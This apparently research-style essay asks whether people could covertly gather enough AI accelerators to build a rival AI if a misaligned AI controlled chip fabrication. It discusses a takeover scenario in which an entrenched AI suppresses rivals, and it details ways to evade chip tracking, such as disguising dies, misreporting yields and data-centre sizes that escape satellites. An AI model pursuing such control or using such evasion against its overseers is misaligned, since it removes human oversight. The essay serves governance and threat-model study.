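# Acquiring AI accelerators when an adversary controls semiconductor fabrication

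## The scenario and the technical background

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers of advanced AI train and run their systems on thousands of them at a time. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones. Researchers in AI governance mostly see this bottleneck as a chance for governments to decide who may build powerful AI, but an AI that gained control of it could also use it against people.

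Suppose a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, has gained lasting control over key institutions and industries, including the leading-edge chip factories (fabs), the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the sale of AI chips (accelerators). People who hope to dislodge it set out to build a rival AI in secret. Could they obtain enough accelerators? Nobody has observed such a situation, so the evidence has to come from related sources, such as chip smuggling cases, sales data and proposals for enforcing AI treaties.

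### Why an entrenched AI would want to stop a rival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. A superintelligent machine is one of his examples. He wrote that a singleton might arise if an agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, then used its superiority to keep others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security".

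An entrenched AI would have an obvious reason to block other AIs, because a rival of similar ability could out-plan it, find its weaknesses and undo what it was trying to achieve. It would have this reason almost regardless of its goals, even if it had no hostility towards people.

Bostrom's note is more about what a singleton could do than what it would want, and he allowed that singletons might be good, bad or neutral. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that set them against humanity, and that humanity would lose the resulting contest by a wide margin. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, replies that the book leaves the central questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

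The scenario requires an adversary strong enough to control the chip industry but with gaps in what it can see or reach. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how one-sided the contest would be, there may be nobody left to run a covert project. The project would also fail by definition if the AI were a singleton in Bostrom's strict sense. Gaps in the adversary's control are at least plausible, since Bostrom thought that wider use of cryptography might hinder singletons that depend on centralised control. He also pointed out that a machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life if it merely enforced certain background conditions. A covert project facing such a singleton might not know which purchases the adversary was watching.

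### What an accelerator does

A neural network is, for the most part, a very long series of multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to the specifications that Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compiled. Over one day at that speed it would perform

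9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

In practice, chips run below their theoretical peak speed. Blablová and Rahman report a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which H100s reached 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s on large matrix multiplications.

"16-bit" refers to precision, the number of binary digits that represent each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, so a figure in FLOP/s is hard to interpret without knowing the precision.

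Developers can increase training computation by using more chips, using better chips or training for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training computation, longer training for about 33% and better chips for about 27%. A project short of accelerators can therefore make up part of the shortfall by training for longer, provided that it stays hidden for the extra time.

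The quality of a chip depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), but these names no longer correspond to the length of anything on the chip. Finer nodes fit more transistors into the same area and use less energy per operation. "Leading-edge" here means the 5 nm class and finer, and "older" means 7 nm and coarser. Older nodes can still produce useful chips. For example, Huawei's Ascend 910C, a 7 nm product, has about three quarters of the H100's peak speed at 16 bits.

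### Why the memory has to be fast

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. An H100 can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes per second, and it can perform about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so the chip has to use each number it fetches in about 600 operations to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Training usually keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, because the chip applies each of the model's weights (its learned numbers) to many examples at once. When the chip generates text for a single user, it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per fragment of text before it must fetch the next weight, so it would spend less than 1% of its time on arithmetic. Operators recover much of the idle time by serving many users together, but memory speed still limits them. Designers therefore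 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Joining the stacks and the processor on a shared base is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging.

Memory bandwidth has also improved more slowly than computing speed, a gap that engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years. In the specifications from Blablová and Rahman, the gap widens between 2017 and 2022, then narrows slightly with Nvidia's B200. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

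| Accelerator | Release | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Bandwidth between chips (GB/s) | Operations per byte fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 300 | 139 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1.5 | 600 | 208 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3.3 | 900 | 300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 376 | 1.6 | 392 | 235 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 281 |
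| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 3.2 | 540 | 235 |

The bandwidth between chips matters because a large model does not fit on one accelerator, and the chips training it must keep exchanging results. Nvidia's own link carries up to 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, while PCIe 4.0, a common general-purpose connection, carries 64. Loose chips without fast links are much less useful than the same chips in the systems their makers designed for them.

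### What an H100-equivalent measures and hides

Accelerators differ so much that a bare count of chips is misleading. The usual remedy is to convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this with peak 8-bit speeds:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100).

One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). About one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100e. The world's cumulative stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

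The choice of precision usually makes little difference to the conversion, but it can matter for old chips. The V100 does its fastest AI arithmetic at 16 bits. It counts as about an eighth of an H100 when compared with the H100's 16-bit speed, but only about a sixteenth when compared with the H100's 8-bit speed.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent (H100e) an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, which are sometimes disputed or missing. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion FLOP/s. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed. They estimated that Huawei produced roughly 450,000 chips in 2024, equivalent to 180,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 130,000 to 240,000 H100e. The interval reflects uncertainty about both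 the chips' specifications and how many Huawei made.

A more serious problem for a covert project is that the H100e unit leaves out memory, links between chips and software. In 2022 the Ascend 910B offered as many 16-bit operations per dollar as the H100, but Blablová and Rahman judge it less usable for large modern workloads because it moves data more slowly. They add that developers find Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI has since built an index of how well chips run trained models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips account for most of the difference, as seems likely, a stockpile of old accelerators would run AI agents worse than its total in H100e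 suggests.

### Three cases of control

The difficulty of the covert project's task depends on how far the adversary's control extends. Controlling a company here means deciding what it makes and who receives its products, and being able to read its records.

| Case | What the adversary controls | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | New leading-edge production | Resale of new chips, lithography machines, installed chips, older fabs |
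| Main | Also lithography and the distribution of chips, with the records of both | Installed chips, and older fabs with the machines they already own |
| Harder | Also installed chips and older fabs | Chips missing from every record, and any fabrication line that people build in secret |

In the easier case, the adversary can refuse to supply a buyer it distrusts, but it can't track an accelerator for long after it leaves the factory. In the main case, it can also look up who bought which chips and lithography machines, including purchases made before it took over, and it can refuse new machines to a fab that might help the project. Owners of existing chips can still run them as they please. In the harder case, owners lose that freedom, and the project has to rely on hardware the adversary has failed to count.

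The cases are divided according to how concentrated ownership is in each part of the industry. A handful of companies dominate leading-edge production and lithography, whereas installed chips are spread among a great many owners and would be much harder to take over. One case may also lead to another. An adversary that held only the fabs would have strong reason to extend its control to distribution, so a covert project that starts in the easier case should not count on staying there.

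### The reverse situation: enforcing a treaty on AI

The closest detailed literature reverses the roles and assumes that governments have agreed to limit AI development and must stop anyone from running a secret project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for doing this and divides the enforcer's work into three jobs: keeping monitored data centres within the rules, tracking every new chip to a monitored data centre, and finding hidden chips. A covert project would look for a failure in any of these.

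They think tracking new chips is feasible today because so few companies make the critical parts. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. They also think nobody can currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because such a plant is too large and complex.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to break down at finding hidden chips. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, because their cooling plant is unusually large for the size of the building. The paper equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e, based on power draw rather than any stated precision. A site with 1,000 H100e needs only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if its owner is actively hiding it. These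 numbers are uncertain. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of open satellite data, in which a classifier caught every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

None of this carries over directly, because a treaty's enforcers are human and bound by law. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty barriers may become constraints before the technical limits do. An entrenched AI could search buildings without a warrant and demand every utility's meter readings. Because their analysis sets the law aside, it fits such an enforcer better than it fits the governments it was written for.

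In a treaty scenario, the hidden project may be run by a state, which can deny overflight to surveillance aircraft, guard a site and run its own power stations. People plotting under an entrenched AI would have none of these advantages unless some government had remained outside the adversary's control. Estimates of what a determined state could conceal are therefore likely to overstate what these people could hide.

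Both differences make the covert project harder, but the adversary has a handicap that the treaty's enforcers don't. Governments that want less AI can close the fabs. An entrenched AI runs on accelerators and presumably wants more of them, so it has to keep production going, with the workers, shipments and spare parts that involves. It may also get less help from informants. Treaty proposals rely on whistleblowers to find what satellites miss. People might be slower to report a neighbour to a machine that rules them than to an inspectorate their own government had set up, although a ruler that controls the economy could offer large rewards or make threats.

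## How many accelerators a covert project would need

The total computation in a training run depends on four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain on average. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, it performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and 10,000 of them perform about 1.25 × 10²⁶.

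In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, and estimated that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of the leading closed models of 2026 may have used more, but there seem to be no reliable public estimates for them. A run of Grok 4's size would take 40,000 H100s for a year.

The table below adds a smaller and a much larger training run for comparison. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* argues that a US government project could complete a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The chip counts are calculated with the formula.

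| Training run | FLOP | H100s for one year at 40% utilisation | H100s for one year at 15% utilisation | H100s for three years at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 4,300 | 530 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 107,000 | 13,000 |
| Possible US national project (2027) | 2 × 10²⁹ | 16 million | 43 million | 5.3 million |

Reaching 40% of its chips' peak speed in training might be a good result for a covert project. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% for two Chinese developers training on H800s, which match the H100's peak speed but have slower memory and links. Chips spread over several sites with slow connections between them also train less efficiently than the same chips in one building.

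### Experiments and reinforcement learning

The final training run accounts for less than half of what a developer spends on computing. Developers also test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. They calculated the Chinese figures from stock market filings and their own estimates of training costs, so the error bars are wide. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without its video models.

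Developers mostly rent chips by the hour, so their spending is a fair guide to how many chips they use. At those ratios, a project whose final run took 40,000 H100s for a year would need 180,000 to 420,000 chip-years in total, or 35,000 to 83,000 chips running constantly for five years.

A latecomer may need much less, because it can skip experiments whose results others have already published. Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of this effect. MiniMax, which trails the leaders, had the highest share, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Both companies still worked on a modest scale, with MiniMax spending $141 million on computing for research in a year and Z.ai spending $216 million. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume ($1.50 to $3.00 an hour), this would have paid for 5,000 to 11,000 chips running all year at MiniMax and 8,000 to 16,000 at Z.ai. The two companies are probably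 the best real examples of what a small developer can do with about 10,000 chips, although both could learn from stronger competitors and recruit openly.

Reinforcement learning needs extra chips for a different reason. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model spends most of this time generating text, which uses only a small part of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text and at 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, a given number of FLOP takes four times as many chips as at 40%.

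### Starting from open weights

The project might avoid the largest use of compute by starting from a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone who saved a copy before the takeover could continue training it. Further reinforcement learning with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's training total, would occupy about 16,000 H100s for a year at 10% utilisation. A smaller effort, such as adapting the model to a narrow set of tasks, could need far fewer.

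Another shortcut is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the early language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the computation used to train BERT. Both models were tiny by today's standards, and the 3% excludes the training of BERT itself, which had to come first.

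Distillation works best with a strong teacher, and under an entrenched AI the strongest available teacher would be the adversary. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. A covert project that tried to distill the adversary this way would risk exposing itself, and the adversary could answer with subtly bad data. Running a teacher on the project's own chips would be safer, but would limit the project to open models. The project would also have to make sure that those models didn't share the adversary's goals, which having more chips would not guarantee.

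### Running many copies

A finished model needs chips to run on. The project could use the model to write code, plan operations or do further AI research, and more copies could do more of this work at once. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token (fragment of text), with two operations per weight, takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An H100 at 10% utilisation performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 500 tokens per second, which is enough to run ten copies at 50 tokens per second each.

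By this estimate, 10,000 chips could run 100,000 copies, or 10,000 copies of a model ten times as large. The actual numbers would also depend on memory, and long tasks use a lot of it. Still, a stock of chips large enough to train a model can run many copies of it once training ends.

A covert project also has no customers, so it could do without almost all of the computing that an AI company uses to serve its products. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving its products in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it had around a billion users.

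### How fast better algorithms reduce the need

As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured this by starting from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

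E is the error that remains however large the model and the dataset become, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so a 2023 model counts as larger than a 2013 model with the same number of weights. They found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023.

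More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates faster progress than earlier work did, though its results are broadly consistent with that work. Epoch AI's article on software progress gives a guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives higher estimates still. The analysis takes models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model, then fits a line for each level. The median line gives 16× a year, and an average with subjective weights gives 60×. The researcher's forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

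At the other extreme, Steven Byrnes thinks in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that improvements to the core learning algorithm have contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. His estimate excludes the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and better data, which he counts separately. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he has no experience of training language models.

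The next table applies these rates to the 40,000 chips that a run of Grok 4's size takes.

| Annual fall in computation needed | Source of the rate | H100s needed after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, core algorithms only | 31,000 | 18,000 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 13,000 | 1,500 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, author's guess | 4,000 | 40 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2,500 | 10 |
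| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 670 | fewer than 1 |

The rates in the lower rows are hard to believe over three years, and nobody has shown that they last that long. Epoch AI's article points out that each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and that some fits have produced absurd results, such as 30,000× a year. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

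The rate of algorithmic progress affects how long the project should train. Suppose it has a deadline T years away and waits s years before starting, while algorithms improve by a factor g each year. Its effective computation is proportional to (T − s) × gˢ, which is largest when the training time T − s equals 1 ÷ ln g. The best run lasts 11 months if algorithms improve 3× a year, and almost four years if they improve 1.3× a year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* applies similar reasoning to commercial developers, who also gain better chips and bigger budgets by waiting. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips gains only better algorithms, so long runs suit it better than a company, at least until the chips wear out.

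### Why a project short of chips may miss these gains

All the estimates of fast algorithmic progress are for an industry whose computing power was growing quickly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of the progress depends on that growth. They first removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than 2×. All of them together made the model 7.9× as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced, but multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7×.

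Adding other innovations from the literature, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100× at small scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000× for 2012 to 2023. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9× at one level of error to 29× at a lower one. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically.

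This objection to a covert project is weaker than it may seem. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the extrapolation ends near 10²³ FLOP. A project with 10,000 H100s could do a thousand times more than that in a year, so it would already get most of the benefit of Transformers. Later innovations would be a problem if they help only at the adversary's scale. The project couldn't use them, and it couldn't easily discover them, because the experiments that would reveal them are too large.

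Better data may be harder to obtain than better algorithms. Epoch AI's article attributes much of the measured progress to data, on which leading developers spend billions of dollars. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell about 600×, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026. Byrnes suggests a rough breakdown of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning the software to the hardware and 8× from data. A project with fixed hardware would not get the 6× from cheaper hardware, leaving 100× over seven years, or about 1.9× a year. If it also could not improve its data, it would get only 12.5×, or 1.4× a year.

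Even those rates depend on people doing the research and sharing it. An entrenched AI would have little reason to let people publish better training methods, so the project would have to find most of them itself. A planner might hope for 3× a year but should probably assume less than 2×.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models a covert project in some detail. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and put almost all chips in data centres that both sides can inspect. *AI 2040* recommends this course and calls it Plan A. In one branch, China cheats and hides about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of which go to AI research.

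*Introducing Plan A* (Scott Alexander, 2026) describes the loophole as the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to trace. This is consistent with the figure of 500,000 if the 1.5% refers to chips in China alone, since 500,000 is 1.5% of about 33 million.

According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects this covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The forecasters give the project about a 10% chance of building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

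The forecasters expect the project to take ten years because it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and they consider computing power a main driver of progress. It would take that long even though it would start from the knowledge of that time, when the companies were about to finish the same work. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not intervened. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox likewise report that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

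By the formula above, 500,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough for twelve training runs of Grok 4's size. The long delay therefore comes from how advanced the target is and how much compute the experiments along the way require. Building only a model like those of 2025 would take a small fraction of those chips.

The Chinese project in this scenario would have several advantages over people resisting an entrenched AI. A state can hide a site more easily, and China can set chips aside before the deal takes effect. Plan A also makes all research public, so the covert project gets every new algorithm, although the two governments try to get most of their progress from additional computing power, partly for this reason. The resisters would probably have fewer chips and no such supply of published research. If the AI Futures Project is right about the Chinese project,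 the resisters should expect to take longer than a decade to reach the same target.

### Could a new method run on modest hardware?

Everything so far assumes that the project builds something like today's language models. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace them. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses an old scenario, called "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power.

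In his essay on algorithmic progress, he writes that the method he has in mind wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities and, if implemented efficiently, would need very little computation to reach human-level intelligence. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known.

He uses his low estimate of progress in language models to support this, though it may seem to contradict it. He argues that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that a given approach allows. He thinks the history of language models fits that view, because the core algorithm improved only modestly after the Transformer. A new approach would then also get close to its limit soon after its discovery, so powerful systems could appear suddenly. He concedes that the analogy is weak evidence either way.

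In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader warned that researchers would probably find and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The AI Futures Project considers such a sudden discovery unlikely. Researchers have rarely found architectures that overtake the leading ones with far less computation, and people have long thought about brain-like designs without success.

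The 90% figure doesn't prove Byrnes wrong. It resembles the result of Gundlach and colleagues, who studied known changes to language models and couldn't test a method that nobody has invented. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that progress can favour small scales, and gives the example of LSTMs from the 1990s, which can outperform Transformers on some tasks. The record of failure is a stronger argument against Byrnes. His strongest support is the human brain, which learns a great deal on about 20 watts.

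If he is right, a covert project could manage with a few accelerators or perhaps an ordinary computer, and controlling the fabs would give the adversary little protection. But the adversary could look for the same method with more researchers and more chips, and after finding it could run far more copies. It may well have found the method already, or may itself run on it. A small project couldn't schedule the discovery and might never make it, so it would still want chips.

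### Matching the adversary or passing a threshold

A covert project could not hope to acquire enough chips to match its adversary's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI), inferred largely from electrical power, add up to about 6.1 million H100e in use at the end of 2025. That is more than 600 times a stock of 10,000 H100e. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that by June 2030 a single leading system will contain 2 million AI chips and draw 9 gigawatts. An adversary that controlled the fabs could add chips every month while the project's chips wore out.

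A fixed threshold is much easier to reach. Perhaps the rival only has to be good enough to find one serious flaw in the adversary's software, or to help people design a defence that they couldn't design alone. In that case the project would need less compute each year as methods improved, however many chips the adversary added. *GATE* raises the possibility that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it produces new ones, which would favour a project aiming at a fixed level. For a threshold near Grok 4's level, 10,000 to 20,000 H100e might be enough if the project starts from good open weights, and 35,000 to 83,000 over five years if it trains from scratch and experiments as much as companies do.

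The scaling law is also somewhat encouraging, because each tenfold increase in weights and data removes less error than the one before. A project with 1% of the adversary's chips could therefore build a model much more than 1% as capable. But the number of copies it could run would fall in proportion to its chips. For every copy looking for a flaw in the adversary's defences, the adversary could assign hundreds of similar copies to find and repair the flaw first.

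The number of chips needed to dislodge an entrenched AI would therefore rise as the AI's own stock grew, though probably more slowly. The AI Futures Project draws a similar contrast between two versions of the treaty. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips confers little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has large and growing stocks. It might confer a large advantage if governments had dismantled the chip industry, because the hidden project would then face no powerful AI. People resisting an entrenched AI would be in the first situation, facing an opponent with far more computing power.

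## Who controls chip production and what they can count

A covert project that needed 10,000 accelerators would require a fraction of 1% of what the industry makes in a year. That might be few enough to go missing unnoticed, depending on how many companies handle a chip on its way to a buyer and how accurately an adversary in control of those companies could count the chips.

### From a design to a working server

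Every accelerator starts as a design. The leading designers in the United States are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia is by far the largest, and its products took about 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data. A finished design is a set of files, so anyone with a copy could skip the design stage, but only if they used a fab that runs the process the design was made for.

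The fab then needs masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer of the circuit. Large chipmakers make many of their advanced masks themselves. A lithography machine prints the patterns one after another onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which print the finest layers. A second supplier would probably need many years to develop one.

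TSMC dominates wafer processing, though its share depends on how the market is defined. It had a record 72.5% of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that figure includes older nodes. In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) forecasts a 44% share for the year in a wider market that also counts companies making their own designs. Epoch AI assumes a share of 85% to 95% at 5 nm and finer, the range that matters for new accelerators.

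Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at the leading edge. Both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). They would be the quickest replacements for TSMC, although a designer would have to rework its chip for their processes. An adversary would therefore want to control all three.

Three companies make the memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the HBM market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) describes the rapid growth of CXMT, a Chinese maker of ordinary memory that may use the money from its stock market listing to expand into HBM. Even the established companies take years to add capacity, and their main new memory fabs will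 not start production until 2028, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's research.

TSMC also joins the memory to the processor, using a packaging process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. TSMC can expand quickly, but a newcomer would first have to learn the process. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's capacity grew from about 15,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and Zeng reports a target of 125,000.

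Testing and cutting up the finished wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more. Companies such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo then build the accelerators into servers and sell them. Many firms can assemble a server, so this stage would be the easiest to replace and the hardest for an adversary to control completely.

### Stopping, rationing and recording

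According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), governments that controlled chip manufacturing could shut down fabs, cap the number of chips, allow only approved designs, and withhold EUV machines and materials. An entrenched AI that needed chips itself would benefit more from rationing chips than from closing fabs.

Supply is rationed, so an unfamiliar buyer asking for 50,000 sets of memory would stand out and have to explain who they were. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. All three memory makers are effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

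Processor dies are easier to disguise. The four designers used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. A front company could try to pass off its order as phone or networking chips. Human managers missed a similar deception when TSMC made dies that reached Huawei through another customer. But the fab needs the full layout to make the masks, and a capable AI reading that layout would probably recognise an accelerator's large blocks of multipliers.

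The third power is to account for every chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a group of governments could do this. They would monitor production at every fab capable of 14 nm or finer, of which Shavit counted fewer than two dozen. At every step, someone would be responsible for each wafer, and later for each die cut from it, and the last holder would have to answer for any that disappeared. A directory would link each chip's permanent identity number to its owner, who would have to report any resale or damage. Inspectors could check the directory by asking to see randomly chosen chips.

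*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would collect several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers to trace chips already sold. It argues that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. People who started hoarding accelerators shortly before a takeover would probably have done so too.

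### Counting chips by wafers and yield

The H100's processor is a single die of about 814 mm². For dies of area S on a wafer of usable diameter d, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

candidates per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S).

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes the outer 3 mm is unusable, so d is 294 mm, and the formula gives 83 − 23 = 60 candidates.

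Some candidates have defects, and some good dies are lost when packaging fails. The number of accelerators is therefore

finished chips = wafers × candidates per wafer × die yield × packaging yield.

Epoch AI estimates die yields at advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, with large dies towards the bottom of the range, and packaging yields for H100-generation chips at 95% to 99%. At a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, a fab would need about 123,000 wafers a year to make 5 million working accelerators. The table shows how many accelerators the same wafers would produce at other yields.

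| Die yield | Packaging yield | Finished chips per wafer | Finished chips from 123,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 28.5 | 3.5 million |
| 70% | 97% | 40.7 | 5.0 million |
| 85% | 99% | 50.5 | 6.2 million |

An inspector who knew the exact number of wafers but only the general range of yields could miscount the chips by more than a million. By reporting a die yield of 69.3% instead of 70%, the fab could hide 1% of its chips. That would be 50,000 chips, more than the 40,000 H100s that a training run of Grok 4's size would occupy for a year.

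Producing 50,000 accelerators would also take few wafers, about 1,200. That is less than five hours of TSMC's output of 5 nm-family wafers, at the shipment rate Epoch AI estimates for late 2025.

### Why an operator can count better than an inspector

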